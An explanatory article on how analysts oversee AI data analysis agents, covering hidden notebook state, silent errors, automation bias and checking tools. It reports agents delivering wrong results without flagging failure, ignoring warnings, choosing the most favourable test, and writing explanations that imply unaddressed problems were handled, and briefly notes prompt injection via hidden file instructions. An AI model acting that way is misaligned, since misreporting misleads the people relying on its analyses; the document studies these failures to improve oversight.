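# Human oversight of AI-assisted data analysis in notebooks and chat interfaces

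## Notebooks, chat windows and the agents that work in them

A data analysis agent is a program built around a large language model that takes a question about data in ordinary language and works towards an answer by writing code, running it and reading the results. It keeps going until it has something to report, whereas a chatbot that only suggests code leaves the user to run it. Analysts mainly use these agents in chat windows, where they upload a spreadsheet to ChatGPT or Claude and ask a question, and in computational notebooks, which are documents that combine blocks of code with their results and explanatory text.

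In both notebooks and chat windows, agents now write the code that analysts used to write themselves. Analysts knew, more or less, what their own code did. Their job now is to explain the question, monitor the agent's work and decide whether to believe the result. How well they can do this depends a good deal on where the code runs, what stays in memory between steps, and how much of either appears on the screen.

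The products are recent. Willison (2025), in *My review of Claude’s new Code Interpreter*, dates Code Interpreter, the feature that let ChatGPT run Python on uploaded files, to early 2023. OpenAI announced expandable tables and charts in *Improvements to data analysis in ChatGPT* in 2024, alongside the GPT-4o model. In October 2024 Anthropic gave Claude a tool that ran JavaScript in the user's browser, and in *Introducing the analysis tool in Claude.ai* it promised "mathematically precise and reproducible" answers, which may hold for the arithmetic but not for the choice of what to compute. In September 2025 Anthropic gave Claude a server-side machine that runs Python. Google tested an agent for its Colab notebooks with selected users in December 2024, and Fine, Kolla and Soloducho (2025) announced it in *Data Science Agent in Colab* the following March. Databricks, a data platform company,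 launched its agent Genie Code in March 2026, according to Gilbane's *Databricks launches Genie Code* (2026). By May 1, 2026, an engineer at the notebook company marimo had explained marimo pair, which gives a coding agent access to a running notebook, in the Real Python podcast episode *Agentic Data Science Pair Programming With marimo pair*. *AI Data Analysis* (2026) lists JetBrains, Snowflake, Hex, Deepnote and Posit among the other companies whose products now keep variables in memory between requests.

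### One request, from question to conclusion

Databricks' *Use Genie Code for data science* includes a sample request to find the top-selling product in a bakery's table of sales transactions. We will use this request as a running example.

The analyst types the request into a side panel and tags the table by name, which gives Genie Code access to the table and its metadata. Genie Code can open only data that the analyst has permission to open. For more complex tasks, it may draw up a step-by-step plan and ask clarifying questions. An obvious question here is whether "top-selling" means most units or most revenue, because a cheap roll may rank above an expensive cake on one measure and below it on the other. If the agent doesn't ask, it chooses a meaning itself, and the answer depends on that choice.

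Next, the agent writes a few lines of code in a new notebook cell to group the transactions by product, add up a column and sort the totals. Depending on the settings, it may wait for the analyst to click Allow or Skip. When the code runs, whatever it prints, such as a table of totals or an error message, goes back to the language model as input for the next step. This feedback makes the program an agent. After an error message, it corrects the code and runs it again. If a column is full of blanks, it may add a cleaning step that nobody asked for. The analyst may sometimes get a choice between Continue and Reject, and can halt the work by clicking a red Stop icon.

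Finally, the agent writes its conclusion, such as which product sells best. The code calculates the totals, and the language model reads them and writes the sentence. That sentence can overstate the results of correct code, or it can be clear but rest on a total that counts some sales twice.

Google's agent follows the same cycle. According to Google Cloud's *Use the Colab Enterprise Data Science Agent with BigQuery*, the agent shows its plan in a chat panel, and the analyst either asks for changes or clicks "Accept & run". The agent then adds code and text to the notebook, and the analyst may need to click "Accept & run" again for later steps. Google's *Supercharge your notebooks* describes the agent as planning, executing, reasoning about results and presenting findings while the user can "stay in control".

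AI-assisted analysis involves two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the agent writes code, runs it, reads the output and rewrites the code. In the outer loop, a person reads and responds. Vendors work hard to let the inner loop run longer on its own. For example, marimo, describing how it built marimo pair, writes that direct feedback from the notebook lets an agent fix its errors and continue "without a person stepping in". This is convenient, but it also leaves the person with more to review when they do look.

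### Cells, the kernel and hidden state

A notebook consists of cells, each holding code or text. A separate process, called the kernel, executes the code and holds the variables in memory. In Jupyter, the most popular notebook system, the user can run cells in any order, run one twice, edit one without running it, or delete one that has already run. The kernel keeps the effects of whatever ran, so its variables may not match the code on the page.

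Three cells are enough to get into difficulty:

```
Cell 1    prices = [10, 12, 11, 95]
Cell 2    prices = [p for p in prices if p < 50]
Cell 3    sum(prices) / len(prices)
```

Suppose cell 1 of a notebook stores four prices, cell 2 removes any of 50 or more, and cell 3 computes the average. Running them in order gives 11.0. If the analyst or the agent then deletes cell 2, the notebook shows four prices and an average of 11.0, which is not the average of those four. Rerunning cell 3 doesn't help, because the kernel still holds the shortened list. A colleague who opens the notebook later and runs it from the top will get 32.0.

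Editing a cell can be just as misleading. Suppose the analyst keeps cell 2 but raises the cutoff from 50 to 100 to let the 95 back in, then reruns cells 2 and 3. The average is still 11.0 because cell 2 filters the list in memory, and its first run already removed the 95 from that list. To restore the 95, the analyst has to rerun cell 1 first.

Programmers call this hidden state. *FlowBook* (2026) calls a notebook "output consistent" when its recorded outputs match what the current cells would produce if someone ran them from top to bottom, starting with empty memory. Neither version of the example meets this definition. Standard Jupyter doesn't alert users when a notebook stops being consistent. It does show a counter beside each cell that records the order of runs, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) notes that deleting or rerunning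 cells makes the counter skip numbers. In the example, the surviving cells would be numbered 1 and 3. But a gap shows only that something happened. *Fine-Grained Lineage for Safer Notebook Interactions* (2020) points out that users have to remember what they did, because the screen generally doesn't show enough to reconstruct it. Participants in *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) described solving the problem by restarting the kernel and rerunning everything. That can be slow with a large dataset, and people like notebooks partly because they can load the data once and reuse it.

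All of this predates agents, but it matters more with them because the person who must remember what ran is no longer the one who ran it. *Plainbook* (2026) adds that hidden state particularly hinders people who work in natural language, since they cannot easily track the variables or how the code changes them.

Then there is the way agents repair their own mistakes. *CRANE-LLM* (2026), which concerns crashes in machine learning notebooks, explains that a cell that fails halfway leaves the kernel partly updated: the lines before the crash have taken effect and the lines after it have not. It cites an earlier finding that about 74% of real-world notebooks contain cells that can do this kind of damage. Imagine a cell whose first line raises every price by 10% and whose second line has a typo. The agent runs it, gets an error, fixes the typo and runs the whole cell again. The second run succeeds,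 and a price of 10 is now 12.1 where it should be 11. The code on the page is correct, so reading it will not expose the problem. (Errors of this kind, which raise no message, are a large subject of their own.)

Models also struggle to keep track of long sessions. *AI Data Analysis* reports that the best model scored 48.45% on LongDS-Bench, a test of 68 tasks spread over 2,225 conversational turns. The paper attributes the difficulty to keeping the state correct as the session evolves.

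Chat windows have the same problem. According to OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT runs some analyses in a stateful Jupyter environment, so there is a kernel behind the conversation. For developers who build on Claude, Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a configuration in which Python variables persist from one request to the next. A filter applied for the third question can therefore still affect the answer to the ninth. A notebook user can at least compare the page with what is in memory, while a chat user has to scroll back through the conversation and open the code step by step.

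### What reactive notebooks change

A reactive notebook is designed to prevent the mismatch. The software works out which variables each cell creates and uses, and builds a graph of the dependencies. According to marimo's *Running cells*, when a user runs a cell, every other cell that refers to its variables runs again with the latest data. If that would take too long, the user can have marimo mark those cells as stale so they can be run later.

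marimo would reject the three cells above as they stand, because two of them define `prices`. The analyst has to give the filtered list its own name, say `kept`, and average that. After this small chore the example behaves. Raise the cutoff to 100, run cell 2, and cell 3 changes to 32.0 unprompted. Delete cell 2, and marimo removes `kept` from memory and reruns the cells that refer to it, so that cell 3 stops with an error where Jupyter would have gone on displaying 11.0. An ugly error is much the better outcome, since nobody will paste it into a report.

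marimo applies the same rules to agents, a little more strictly. An agent in marimo pair submits its changes to cells as a batch. Before applying them, marimo checks for syntax errors, names defined in two cells, circular dependencies and removed names that other cells still use. If any check fails, it rejects the whole batch and identifies the cells at fault.

The guarantee is incomplete, though. According to marimo's documentation, the software tracks variables but not changes made inside them. If a fourth cell contains `kept.append(95)`, the list in memory grows to four prices, but cell 3 still displays 11.0. So marimo's description of the product as having "no hidden state" is somewhat overstated.

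*Plainbook* is stricter and allows cells to run in only one order. Execution starts from an empty state $s_0$, and the code $c_i$ of cell $i$ runs in the state $s_{i-1}$ left by the previous cell and produces $s_i$. Running cell $i$ therefore always means running $c_1, \ldots, c_i$ in sequence, so each cell has one set of values that a user can check. Users lose the freedom to run cells out of order, which some scientists value for good reasons.

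Either design keeps the page and the memory closer together. Neither has any bearing on whether 50 was a sensible cutoff.

### What the analyst sees by default

The chat window shows the user the least of the analysis. When a user asks ChatGPT about a spreadsheet, it replies with a paragraph, a table or a chart. OpenAI advises users to review the generated code, the outputs and the assumptions before relying on the result, but users have to look for the code. The University of Maine System's *ChatGPT*, a guide for staff and students, directs them to an option named View Analysis, "when it appears in a response". OpenAI's *Extracting insights with ChatGPT data analysis* covers tables, charts, merging and regression but doesn't mention the code, and it assures readers that they don't need to be data scientists to use these techniques. Someone who learned the product from that page would have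 little reason to suspect that there was code to review.

Claude shows somewhat more of the process. When Willison tried it in September 2025, each step appeared as a one-line description, such as "Checking Python version and locations", which expanded to show the command and its output. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* calls these descriptions user-friendly summaries, and recommends that people monitor the work and stop it if Claude uses data unexpectedly. Willison thought this advice came close to "unfairly outsourcing the problem to Anthropic's users". The problem he meant was the risk that hidden instructions in a file could trick Claude into leaking data.

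His test also shows that a person working from a chat can correct visible faults in a chart without reading any code, but can't catch every error that way. He asked Claude to recreate a published line chart from a spreadsheet, then to plot a rolling average over six surveys, then to make the lines less jagged. Claude made the lines slightly thicker. He explained again, and Claude changed how the edges of the lines were rendered. After the third explanation, Claude drew curves. He could see each of these faults in the picture, but the chart would still have looked fine if Claude had averaged five surveys instead of six.

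In a notebook with a built-in agent, the analyst can see the code without asking for it and can edit or rerun any step. Genie Code and the Colab agent both write their work into cells, with outputs below and explanatory text between, while the conversation runs in a side panel. Bai, Huang and Li (2026) argue in *Demonstration of BobFlow* that chat limits analysts to high-level supervision with little visibility, while notebook agents offer more transparency and control. They also think the notebook falls short, because reading code is slow even for programmers and results end up scattered over memory, temporary files, charts and logs. They are presenting a rival design based on diagrams, but the criticism is fair. Showing code does not ensure that anyone reads it. Databricks' *Genie Code features and capabilities* recommends always reviewing generated code before running it, but the product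 also has an auto-approve mode in which the agent runs code without waiting for approval.

marimo pair splits the view. Here the agent is a general coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, which the analyst talks to in a command-line window while the notebook is open in another. marimo gives the agent full access: it can read variables, run cells, and add or remove them. It also has a scratchpad in which it can run Python on the notebook's live variables without changing the notebook, and it turns only the work it wants to preserve into cells. The result is a tidier document than most people would produce by hand. But the notebook then holds a selection, and the agent made it. If the agent tried four ways of handling outliers in the scratchpad and committed one, the notebook contains one. The other three are, at best, somewhere in the agent's own log.

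The analyst sees a bump in a chart, while the agent works on cells and variables. *Point, Revise, Review* (Gyarmati et al., 2026) presents marimo-lens, an add-on that lets the analyst mark the bump and ask about it.

### Oversight before, during and after

Human oversight means keeping an agent's work in line with its purpose and catching its mistakes. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) describes a control portal for agents in general, through which an authorised person supplies context, intervenes when necessary and reviews what the agents have done. These activities happen at different points in the work, and each point is suited to catching different mistakes.

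Before the agent acts, the analyst can clarify the question and read the agent's plan. Typing "top-selling by revenue, excluding refunds" takes a few seconds and helps prevent two mistakes, ranking by the wrong measure and counting refunded sales. But no one can react in advance to surprises in the data, such as a shop that reports its sales in another currency.

While the agent works, the analyst can approve or refuse a step, answer a question, redirect the agent or stop it. *Agent-assisted data science with marimo notebooks* (Ma, 2026) describes sessions in which Ma thinks out loud while the agent types, and he wants a model quick enough to keep the exchange conversational. How well this kind of oversight works depends on what the analyst knows. In *Live-demoing data science in the age of agents* (Ma, 2026), Ma recounts reanalysing his own published data on an enzyme in front of an audience.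 The agent produced the charts quickly but had trouble with a transformation for epistasis, which is how the effects of several mutations combine. Ma knew the right transformation from hard experience. An analyst without that experience would probably have had no reason to stop the agent.

Afterwards, the analyst can read the code, compare the conclusion with the outputs and rerun the notebook on a fresh kernel, which would have caught the deleted cell in the example above. Some systems put almost all the human work at the start and end of the analysis. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) describes software that estimates cause and effect from data without an experiment. One software persona performs the analysis and another criticises it. The accountable human writes the initial plan, later evaluates the executed notebook and the critic's report,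 and can download and rerun the notebook. This spares the analyst interruptions, but it leaves every decision that came up during the analysis to be reviewed after the report is finished.

### Automation bias

Oversight at all three moments depends on the person using the chance to object, and often people don't. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and disregard contrary information from elsewhere, even when that information is correct. Early research on it dealt largely with aircraft cockpits and distinguished two kinds of error.

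An error of commission means following wrong advice. For example, the agent reports that the sourdough loaf is the bakery's top seller. The analyst has last month's till summary, which puts the croissant far ahead, and the bakery has changed nothing since. She trusts the agent over the summary, which she assumes must be out of date, and reports the loaf as the top seller.

An error of omission means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose one branch writes its dates in a different format, and the agent's code turns the dates it cannot read into blanks and drops those rows, removing a fifth of the sales. No error or warning appears, so the analyst assumes the data is sound and never compares the number of rows before and after, which means she has no contrary evidence to overrule.

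An analyst shows bias when she relies on the machine's answer, or on the absence of a warning, instead of making a check she could have made. If she checks what she reasonably can and still misses an obscure fault, she has been unlucky rather than biased. Screen design probably matters more for omissions, since a chat window that hides the code also hides the line that dropped the rows. A better design would have done little for the analyst with the till summary, who already had the right figure in front of her.

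## Errors that run without failing, and automatic checks for them

A silent error is a mistake that raises no error message and produces a plausible but wrong result. The bakery's dropped rows and the 10% price increase that was applied twice are both examples. Because agents repair code that crashes, they have fixed most of the mistakes that raise error messages by the time an analyst looks at the finished work, but the silent errors remain.

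A clean run is weak evidence that the answer is right. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, answer 100 questions from a benchmark of realistic databases by writing a query for each in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Of the 100 queries, 84 ran and 20 returned the right answer. Stronger models score higher, but they make the same kinds of mistake.

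### Two rankings and a 25-row table

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side, which should take five rows. The agent merged the two tables without a key, the column used to match their rows. The software therefore paired every row of one table with every row of the other and produced a well-formed table of 25 rows.

Suppose the rankings were the bakery's five best products by units and by revenue. The croissant, first by units, appears on five rows, each time next to a different product. Every figure is correct, but the rows combine figures for different products, and anyone who adds up the units column will get five times the true total. The software raises no error because pairing every row of one ranking with every row of the other is a valid operation that people sometimes want. An attentive reader would probably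 notice 25 rows where five belong, but few would notice that a flawed key had matched a few hundred sales twice in a table of 40,000.

Merges can also lose rows. In another case, an agent used an inner join, which keeps only rows that have a match in both tables. One year had no match, so it was missing from the result.

Yan and colleagues then measured how often this happens by running DS-STAR, an agent that verifies its own plans and results as it works, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. It scored zero on 580 of them. In 405 of those runs, about 70%, it returned a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure. The count is, if anything, low, because the audit left out runs that earned partial credit.

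The audit sorts silent errors into five categories, which the bakery can illustrate:

- Wrong scope or selection: the agent uses one branch's sales when the question was about all of them.
- Wrong transformation: the agent damages the data while reshaping or combining it, as when a merge multiplies the rows.
- Wrong calculation: the agent averages the daily averages, although busy days ought to count for more.
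- Wrong output: the agent gives a product code where the question asked for a name.
- Fabricated or unsupported data: the agent makes up prices to fill a gap.

*DataSpace* (2026), another benchmark, records similar mistakes, including treating the wrong file as the authoritative source, misinterpreting a column, and converting a correctly read value with the wrong unit. Joining tables seems to be a particular weakness. All six models in the benchmark scored lower on the 113 tasks that required a join than on the 297 that didn't. The Claude model fell from 38.4% to 18.6% and the GPT model from 67.7% to 56.6%, though tasks with joins may be harder in other ways too.

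### How RADAR checks a step before running it

Yan and colleagues built RADAR to catch some of these errors during the analysis. It is a runtime, the software layer that carries out the agent's steps, and it has its own method for first finding and reading the relevant files.

The agent submits every step through one of eight typed operators, which have labelled fields. The Query operator has fields for the SQL, the names of the input tables and the name of the result. Probe reports the most frequent values, range and share of blanks for each column it inspects. Other operators load files, run Python or submit the final answer. The labelled fields let the runtime look up what a step is using, which would be hard to work out from free-form code.

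After each step, the runtime saves an execution record containing the step's arguments, its inputs and details of its output, such as the column names and number of rows. If a later query uses that output, the runtime already has these details.

Before a query runs, the runtime checks it against a list of rules, skipping those that don't fit the query's form or that need facts missing from the records. If the query breaks a rule, the runtime blocks it and sends the agent the conflict, the evidence and some hints for a revision. In the ranking case, the records show five rows in each table, and the query gives no pairing condition. RADAR therefore prompts the agent to add one or to state explicitly that the query should return every combination. The agent then paired the entries by rank.

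The rule about filter values needs more care. Take a filter for sales where the country is "United States", on a column that spells it "USA". The query would run and find nothing. But the runtime can reject it only if it has a full list of the column's values, since a value missing from a partial preview may turn up further down. Let $d_{T,c}$ be the number of distinct non-blank values in column $c$ of table $T$, let $L_{T,c}$ be the list of values that Probe returned, and let $\tau$ be a cap on the length of such lists. The list is complete when

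$$0 < d_{T,c} \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad |L_{T,c}| = |\mathrm{set}(L_{T,c})| = d_{T,c}.$$

The runtime rejects a filter value missing from the list only if the column has at least one distinct value and no more than the cap, and the list has the same number of entries with no repeats. If the column has two distinct values and the list contains USA and Canada, the runtime rejects "United States" and shows the agent the two existing values. If the column has 190 distinct values and the cap is 50, the runtime lets the filter through.

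A suspicious result can be correct. If a filter on sales data returns no rows, the filter may be wrong, or there may have been no matching sales. RADAR runs the query, attaches a diagnosis to the empty result and leaves the decision to the agent.

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR on the same 1,054 tasks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Preview) as the language model in both. RADAR produced 289 silent errors, 28.6% fewer than DS-STAR's 405. It also had fewer runs that delivered nothing, 24 compared with 84, so the reduction in silent errors did not come from more such runs.

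The checks account for only part of RADAR's reduction in silent errors. With the checks, feedback and repairs switched off, RADAR made 377 silent errors. With the checks on but the initial reading of the files switched off, it made 409, slightly more than DS-STAR. Reading the files beforehand therefore mattered at least as much as checking the steps afterwards.

The gains were also uneven. Transformation errors fell from 12.4% of delivered results to 3.7% (roughly 120 runs to 38), while errors of scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6% (about 171 runs to 161). A merge without a key shows up in the sizes of the tables, but a query that reads last year's file or counts refunds as sales uses columns and values that exist in the data, so RADAR's checks find nothing wrong. Even with the checks on, 28.1% of delivered results were silent errors.

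### Going back to the data for a second opinion

RADAR assumes that the data source returns what was requested. Agents often fetch data through an API, a service that programs can query, and an API can return a wrong number while reporting success. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs. Eleven returned a normal-looking but wrong result for at least one request. Typically, the request misnamed a filter, and the API ignored it and counted everything. The worst count was 691 times too large.

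Nothing in such a response gives the fault away, so the remedy is to ask the API more questions. Suppose a catalogue has 120 human tissue samples, 30 of them from the liver. The number of human liver samples plus the number of human samples that are not from the liver must equal the number of human samples, and 30 + 90 does equal 120. If the API ignores the liver filter, it returns 120 for the first question and 120 for the second as well, and 120 + 120 is not 120. In general, for a filter $F$ made of conditions $C_1$ to $C_k$, with $F_{<k}$ the same filter without its last condition, a correct API must satisfy

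$$N(F) + N(F_{<k} \land \neg C_k) = N(F_{<k}),$$

where $N$ is the count it returns. Dip and colleagues put this test, along with some others, into a program called SilentGuard, which sits between the agent and its tools.

Across seven open-weight models, agents gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with a planted fault, and in 70.1% when the program warned them that the count had failed the test. After the warning, the agents' stated confidence dropped sharply and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, but the agents still reported the number. Adding a line to the prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers to 18.2%, with wide variation between models. Withholding the number from the agent reduced them to 1.7%. On three OpenAI models from the GPT-5.6 family, SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%.

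SilentGuard achieves this mostly by declining to answer, and it rarely recovers the right count. A fault that keeps the sums consistent also gets past it. If the catalogue is missing half its liver samples, the parts still add up to the whole. Still, the experiment bears directly on oversight. An analyst might reasonably assume that an agent which receives a warning will act on it or pass it on, and these agents often did neither. (Warnings that go to the user raise separate questions.)

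Alternatively, a second model can review the first one's steps. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that such reviewers miss silent errors when they only read the code. In one case, an agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5 km risk zone around proposed roads on a map of deforestation. The code ran and printed a message that it had saved the file, but the zone was missing from the map. The reviewing model still marked the step correct.

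Qiu and colleagues trained a small reviewer, DataPRM, that runs its own code on the data and can query images. They had it choose the best of 16 attempts at each problem in DABStep, a benchmark of financial data questions that the RADAR study also used. Its choices were right 40.89% of the time, compared with 38.00% for the most common answer among the 16 attempts and 29.11% for a much larger reviewer that only read the steps. Running code helps, but the gain over a simple vote is only about three points, and most of the wrong answers remain.

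### Correct code for the wrong question

In some silent errors, every step is sound, but the agent answers a different question from the one the analyst had in mind.

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks where the prediction target was deliberately made ambiguous. One task originally asked for a prediction of bicycle rentals, in a column named `count`. The researchers renamed that column `val_1`, added a decoy named `val_2` with a similar spread of values, and asked the agent to "predict value". Across 51 such tasks, five agents modelled the wrong column in 39% to 63% of runs. These error rates mean little by themselves, because nothing in the data favoured either column and a random choice would be wrong half the time. The more important result is that the agents' final answers flagged the ambiguity in at most 4% of runs.

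A single question to the user would have identified the right target. When agents could ask a question before starting, GPT-5.4's rate of wrong targets fell from 63% to 24%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 39% to 4%. But the agents were poor judges of when to ask. When prompts encouraged questions, they asked needless ones about style or about things the task already stated. In a companion set of tasks, GPT-5.4 asked nothing when prompts discouraged questions, even where the instructions left out how its predictions would be scored. These rates aren't forecasts for ordinary work, because real columns usually have more helpful names than `val_1`.

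Helpful column names can also mislead. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tests whether LLMs detect that past decisions have shaped the data. Its main example is a child-welfare hotline, where a worker decides whether to screen each call in, which leads to an investigation and possibly family services, or to screen it out. The agency wants a model that estimates a child's risk if nobody steps in. Its records include a column named `re_referred`, which shows whether someone reported the child again within six months. Past investigations and services may have affected those outcomes, so the obvious approach of training a model to predict `re_referred` may not give the agency the estimate it wants.

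Invented numbers show why this goes wrong. Suppose children in group A have a 60% chance of a new report if workers screen them out and 20% if workers screen them in, because the services help. Workers recognise the danger and screen in 90% of them, so the records show new reports for 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 24% of the group. Children in group B have a 30% chance if screened out and 10% if screened in, and workers screen in only 10% of them, so the records show 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 28%. A model trained on these records ranks group B as riskier, although group A would face twice the risk without help. Its predictions reflect how well the hotline used to work, and if the agency follows them, the children whom the services were protecting will lose those services.

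Let $X$ be what the agency knows about a child, $T$ the decision (1 for screened in, 0 for screened out) and $Y$ the recorded outcome. The agency needs $\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X]$, the expected outcome if the worker screens the child out. The obvious model estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, the expected outcome under the workers' past decisions. One remedy is to train only on the cases that workers screened out, which gives $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, T=0]$. This equals the needed quantity under two main assumptions, that workers screened out some cases for every kind of child and that the recorded facts account for any link between the workers' decisions and the children's risk. The second assumption is strong, since a worker on the phone may hear things that never reach a database.

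Zhang and Coston gave models a description of the columns, ten sample rows and a request for code to predict `re_referred` and "inform future screening decisions". The description mentioned that screened-in families received services. Six older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, produced suitable code in 0 of 169 scored responses. Five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did so in 34 of 150. Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 24 of those successes, Fable 5.1 for 7, and the other three models for 3 in 90 attempts.

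The success rates varied by subject. The newer models succeeded in 3 of 150 responses on a healthcare version of the problem and 117 of 150 on one about job training. Zhang and Coston suspect that the job-training data was familiar to the models, because researchers who study cause and effect have used it for decades. An analyst with an unfamiliar dataset should probably expect a success rate closer to those for the other two subjects.

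The request specified both the column to predict and the purpose of the predictions, and the two conflicted. The models wrote code that predicted the specified column, as instructed, but a competent colleague would have pointed out the conflict.

Many of the newer models' responses did mention the problem. In 86 of the 150 child-welfare responses, the explanation noted that past screening had affected the outcomes, but the code did nothing about it. Of these, 63 also included the caveat that the predictions did not represent risk without intervention, so an analyst who read the explanation closely would have learned of the problem in time. The other 23 lacked that caveat, and a reader could easily assume from the mention that the code had dealt with the problem.

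Adding a short paragraph of context greatly improved the results. The newer models wrote suitable code in 448 of 450 responses across the three subjects, and the older models reached 51% in child welfare. But the paragraph included the point that outcomes might differ between the two groups because screening may have protective effects, and a person would have to find the problem before they could write that.

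The assumptions also tended to go unmentioned. When Zhang and Coston told the newer models outright to train on the cases without intervention, only 21.1% of the responses named any assumption behind the method. For the older models the figure was 2.4%. (Claude Opus 4.8 scored all the responses, and on whether the code was suitable its scores matched a human author's in 104 of 105 responses checked from the newer models. Nobody ran the code.)

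Testing the finished model would not reveal the error either. The usual test measures how well the model predicts records set aside from training. But past decisions shaped those records in the same way, so a model of the wrong quantity can score very well.

### Shuffling the data to test a conclusion

The checks so far examine the steps of an analysis. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tests the conclusion instead, by checking whether the agent would have reached it from noise. The method applies to yes-or-no questions and takes many runs.

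The agent answers on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). It analyses the real data 100 times, each time with a small change that shouldn't affect a competent analyst, such as adding irrelevant columns, replacing the column names with generic ones, or opening the question with a strong hint that the answer is yes or no. It then analyses a copy of the data another 100 times, after the researchers have shuffled each column separately. Shuffling keeps the values in each column but removes any relationship between columns, so an agent that still finds one is finding it in noise.

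Two tests compare the results. The Yes check asks whether the average score on the real data is reliably above 50. The Overlap check measures how far the scores on real data resemble the scores on shuffled data. If $f_{\text{alt}}$ and $f_{\text{null}}$ are the two distributions of scores, the overlap is

$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\big(f_{\text{alt}}(x),\, f_{\text{null}}(x)\big)\,dx,$$

which is 0 when they have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. Rewolinski and colleagues treat anything below 0.2 as a pass.

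They tried the method on 11 published datasets with GPT-5.2-Codex as the agent. Five datasets passed both tests. In the other six, they conclude, the data did not properly support a yes, though in five of those the agent's average answer was already no. The sixth, a dataset on schools and their student–teacher ratios, had an average score of 55.8, a mild yes, but its overlap with shuffled data was 0.280. Judged by its average alone, it would have looked as sound as a dataset on mortgage lending, which averaged 53.5 but had an overlap of only 0.102.

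An analyst normally sees one run, and in this study a single run could be badly misleading. The agent answered yes in at least one run on each of the 11 datasets, including those where it usually answered no. It also reported strong relationships in some runs on shuffled data. When the researchers read those analyses, they found that the agent had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and based its answer on the most favourable one.

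Asking the agent how sure it is would take less computation than repeating the analysis, but it doesn't work well. Rewolinski and colleagues had a supervising agent estimate how often a repeat of each analysis would give a more positive answer. The correlation between its estimates and the actual frequencies was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data, where a warning would have been most useful. The full procedure requires 200 runs for a single question. Most verdicts settled within five runs on the real data, but the three closest cases needed far more.

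Passing both tests shows that a conclusion is stable and depends on the data, but the conclusion can still be wrong. The obvious child-welfare model would pass easily despite modeling the wrong quantity, because the patterns in the hotline's records are real and shuffling would destroy them.

### What needs someone who knows the data

A program can check an analysis only against recorded information, such as a row count, a complete list of values or a sum that must balance. Companies can record more of this information than they usually do. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) tests an analytics agent that works from written definitions of a company's measures. After each query, a program confirms that the query applied the filters the definition requires and covered the right period, and that the result is not empty and contains no impossible values. The checks rejected none of 140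 queries known to be correct. But of the answers that passed, 14 of 86 were wrong in one set of questions and 8 of 24 in another. The checks assume that the written definitions are correct, so they can all miss an error in a definition.

Automatic checks can miss errors even when they have a reference query to compare against. Dutta and Moharir compared each of their 100 queries with a reference query, looking for problems such as missing filters and wrong groupings. Of the 39 queries that passed, only 9 gave the right answer. The other 11 right answers came from queries that failed the check and were right by luck. A missing filter may make no difference to the result on today's data but change it a lot next month.

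In the bakery, software can catch a merge that multiplies the sales, a date column that has gone blank, a filter for a product name that nobody uses, or a branch whose prices are ten times higher than the others'. It can't tell whether that branch reports in another currency or specialises in wedding cakes unless someone has recorded it. The owner knows, and once she writes that down, along with a note that "top-selling" means revenue after refunds, a program can enforce both from then on. Other decisions, such as where to put the cutoff for unusual prices, may have several defensible answers. A 95 in a column of tens and twelves may be a typo or the correct price of a very large cake, and someone would need to ask whoever was behind the counter that day.

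## Defensible choices that a finished report does not show

An analytic choice is a decision about data, variables, sample, model or inference on which competent analysts may differ, such as where to put the cutoff for unusual prices. An analysis can easily contain dozens of these choices, and changing one sometimes reverses the conclusion.

### How one dataset yields opposite answers

Suppose the bakery's owner asks whether sales grew last year. She raised her prices, so revenue went up by 4% even though customers bought 3% fewer items. An agent could correctly answer yes if it measures sales in money, or no if it counts items.

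Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, found the same split in financial data. They gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and asked, among other things, how trading volume had changed. The median estimate was a rise of 6.1% a year among agents that measured volume in dollars, and a fall of 4.6% a year among those that counted shares.

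Another question concerned market efficiency, which many agents measured by autocorrelation, the extent to which one price movement predicts the next. Autocorrelation can be negative, and a change from −0.02 to −0.03 is a decline if the agent keeps the minus sign but an increase if the agent drops it. The median trend was −0.6% a year with the sign and +1.6% without it. Dropping the sign takes one function call, which a report could easily leave out.

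Human experts disagree in much the same way. In a many-analyst study, the organisers give independent teams the same data and the same question. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites a well-known example in which 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

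A later study had research teams test whether immigration affects public support for welfare programmes. Borjas and Breznau (2026) examined the work of 71 of these teams in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*. Their earlier working paper, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, reports 1,253 statistical models, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams that favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects than teams that opposed it.

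### What a reviewer cannot see

Suppose Ana and Ben submit identical reports, with the same data, the same code and a p-value of 0.03. Ana settled on her method before she opened the file. Ben had an agent try 40 methods and kept the one that worked best. A reviewer could rerun the code and question every assumption without finding any difference, because Ben's report omits the 39 results he discarded.

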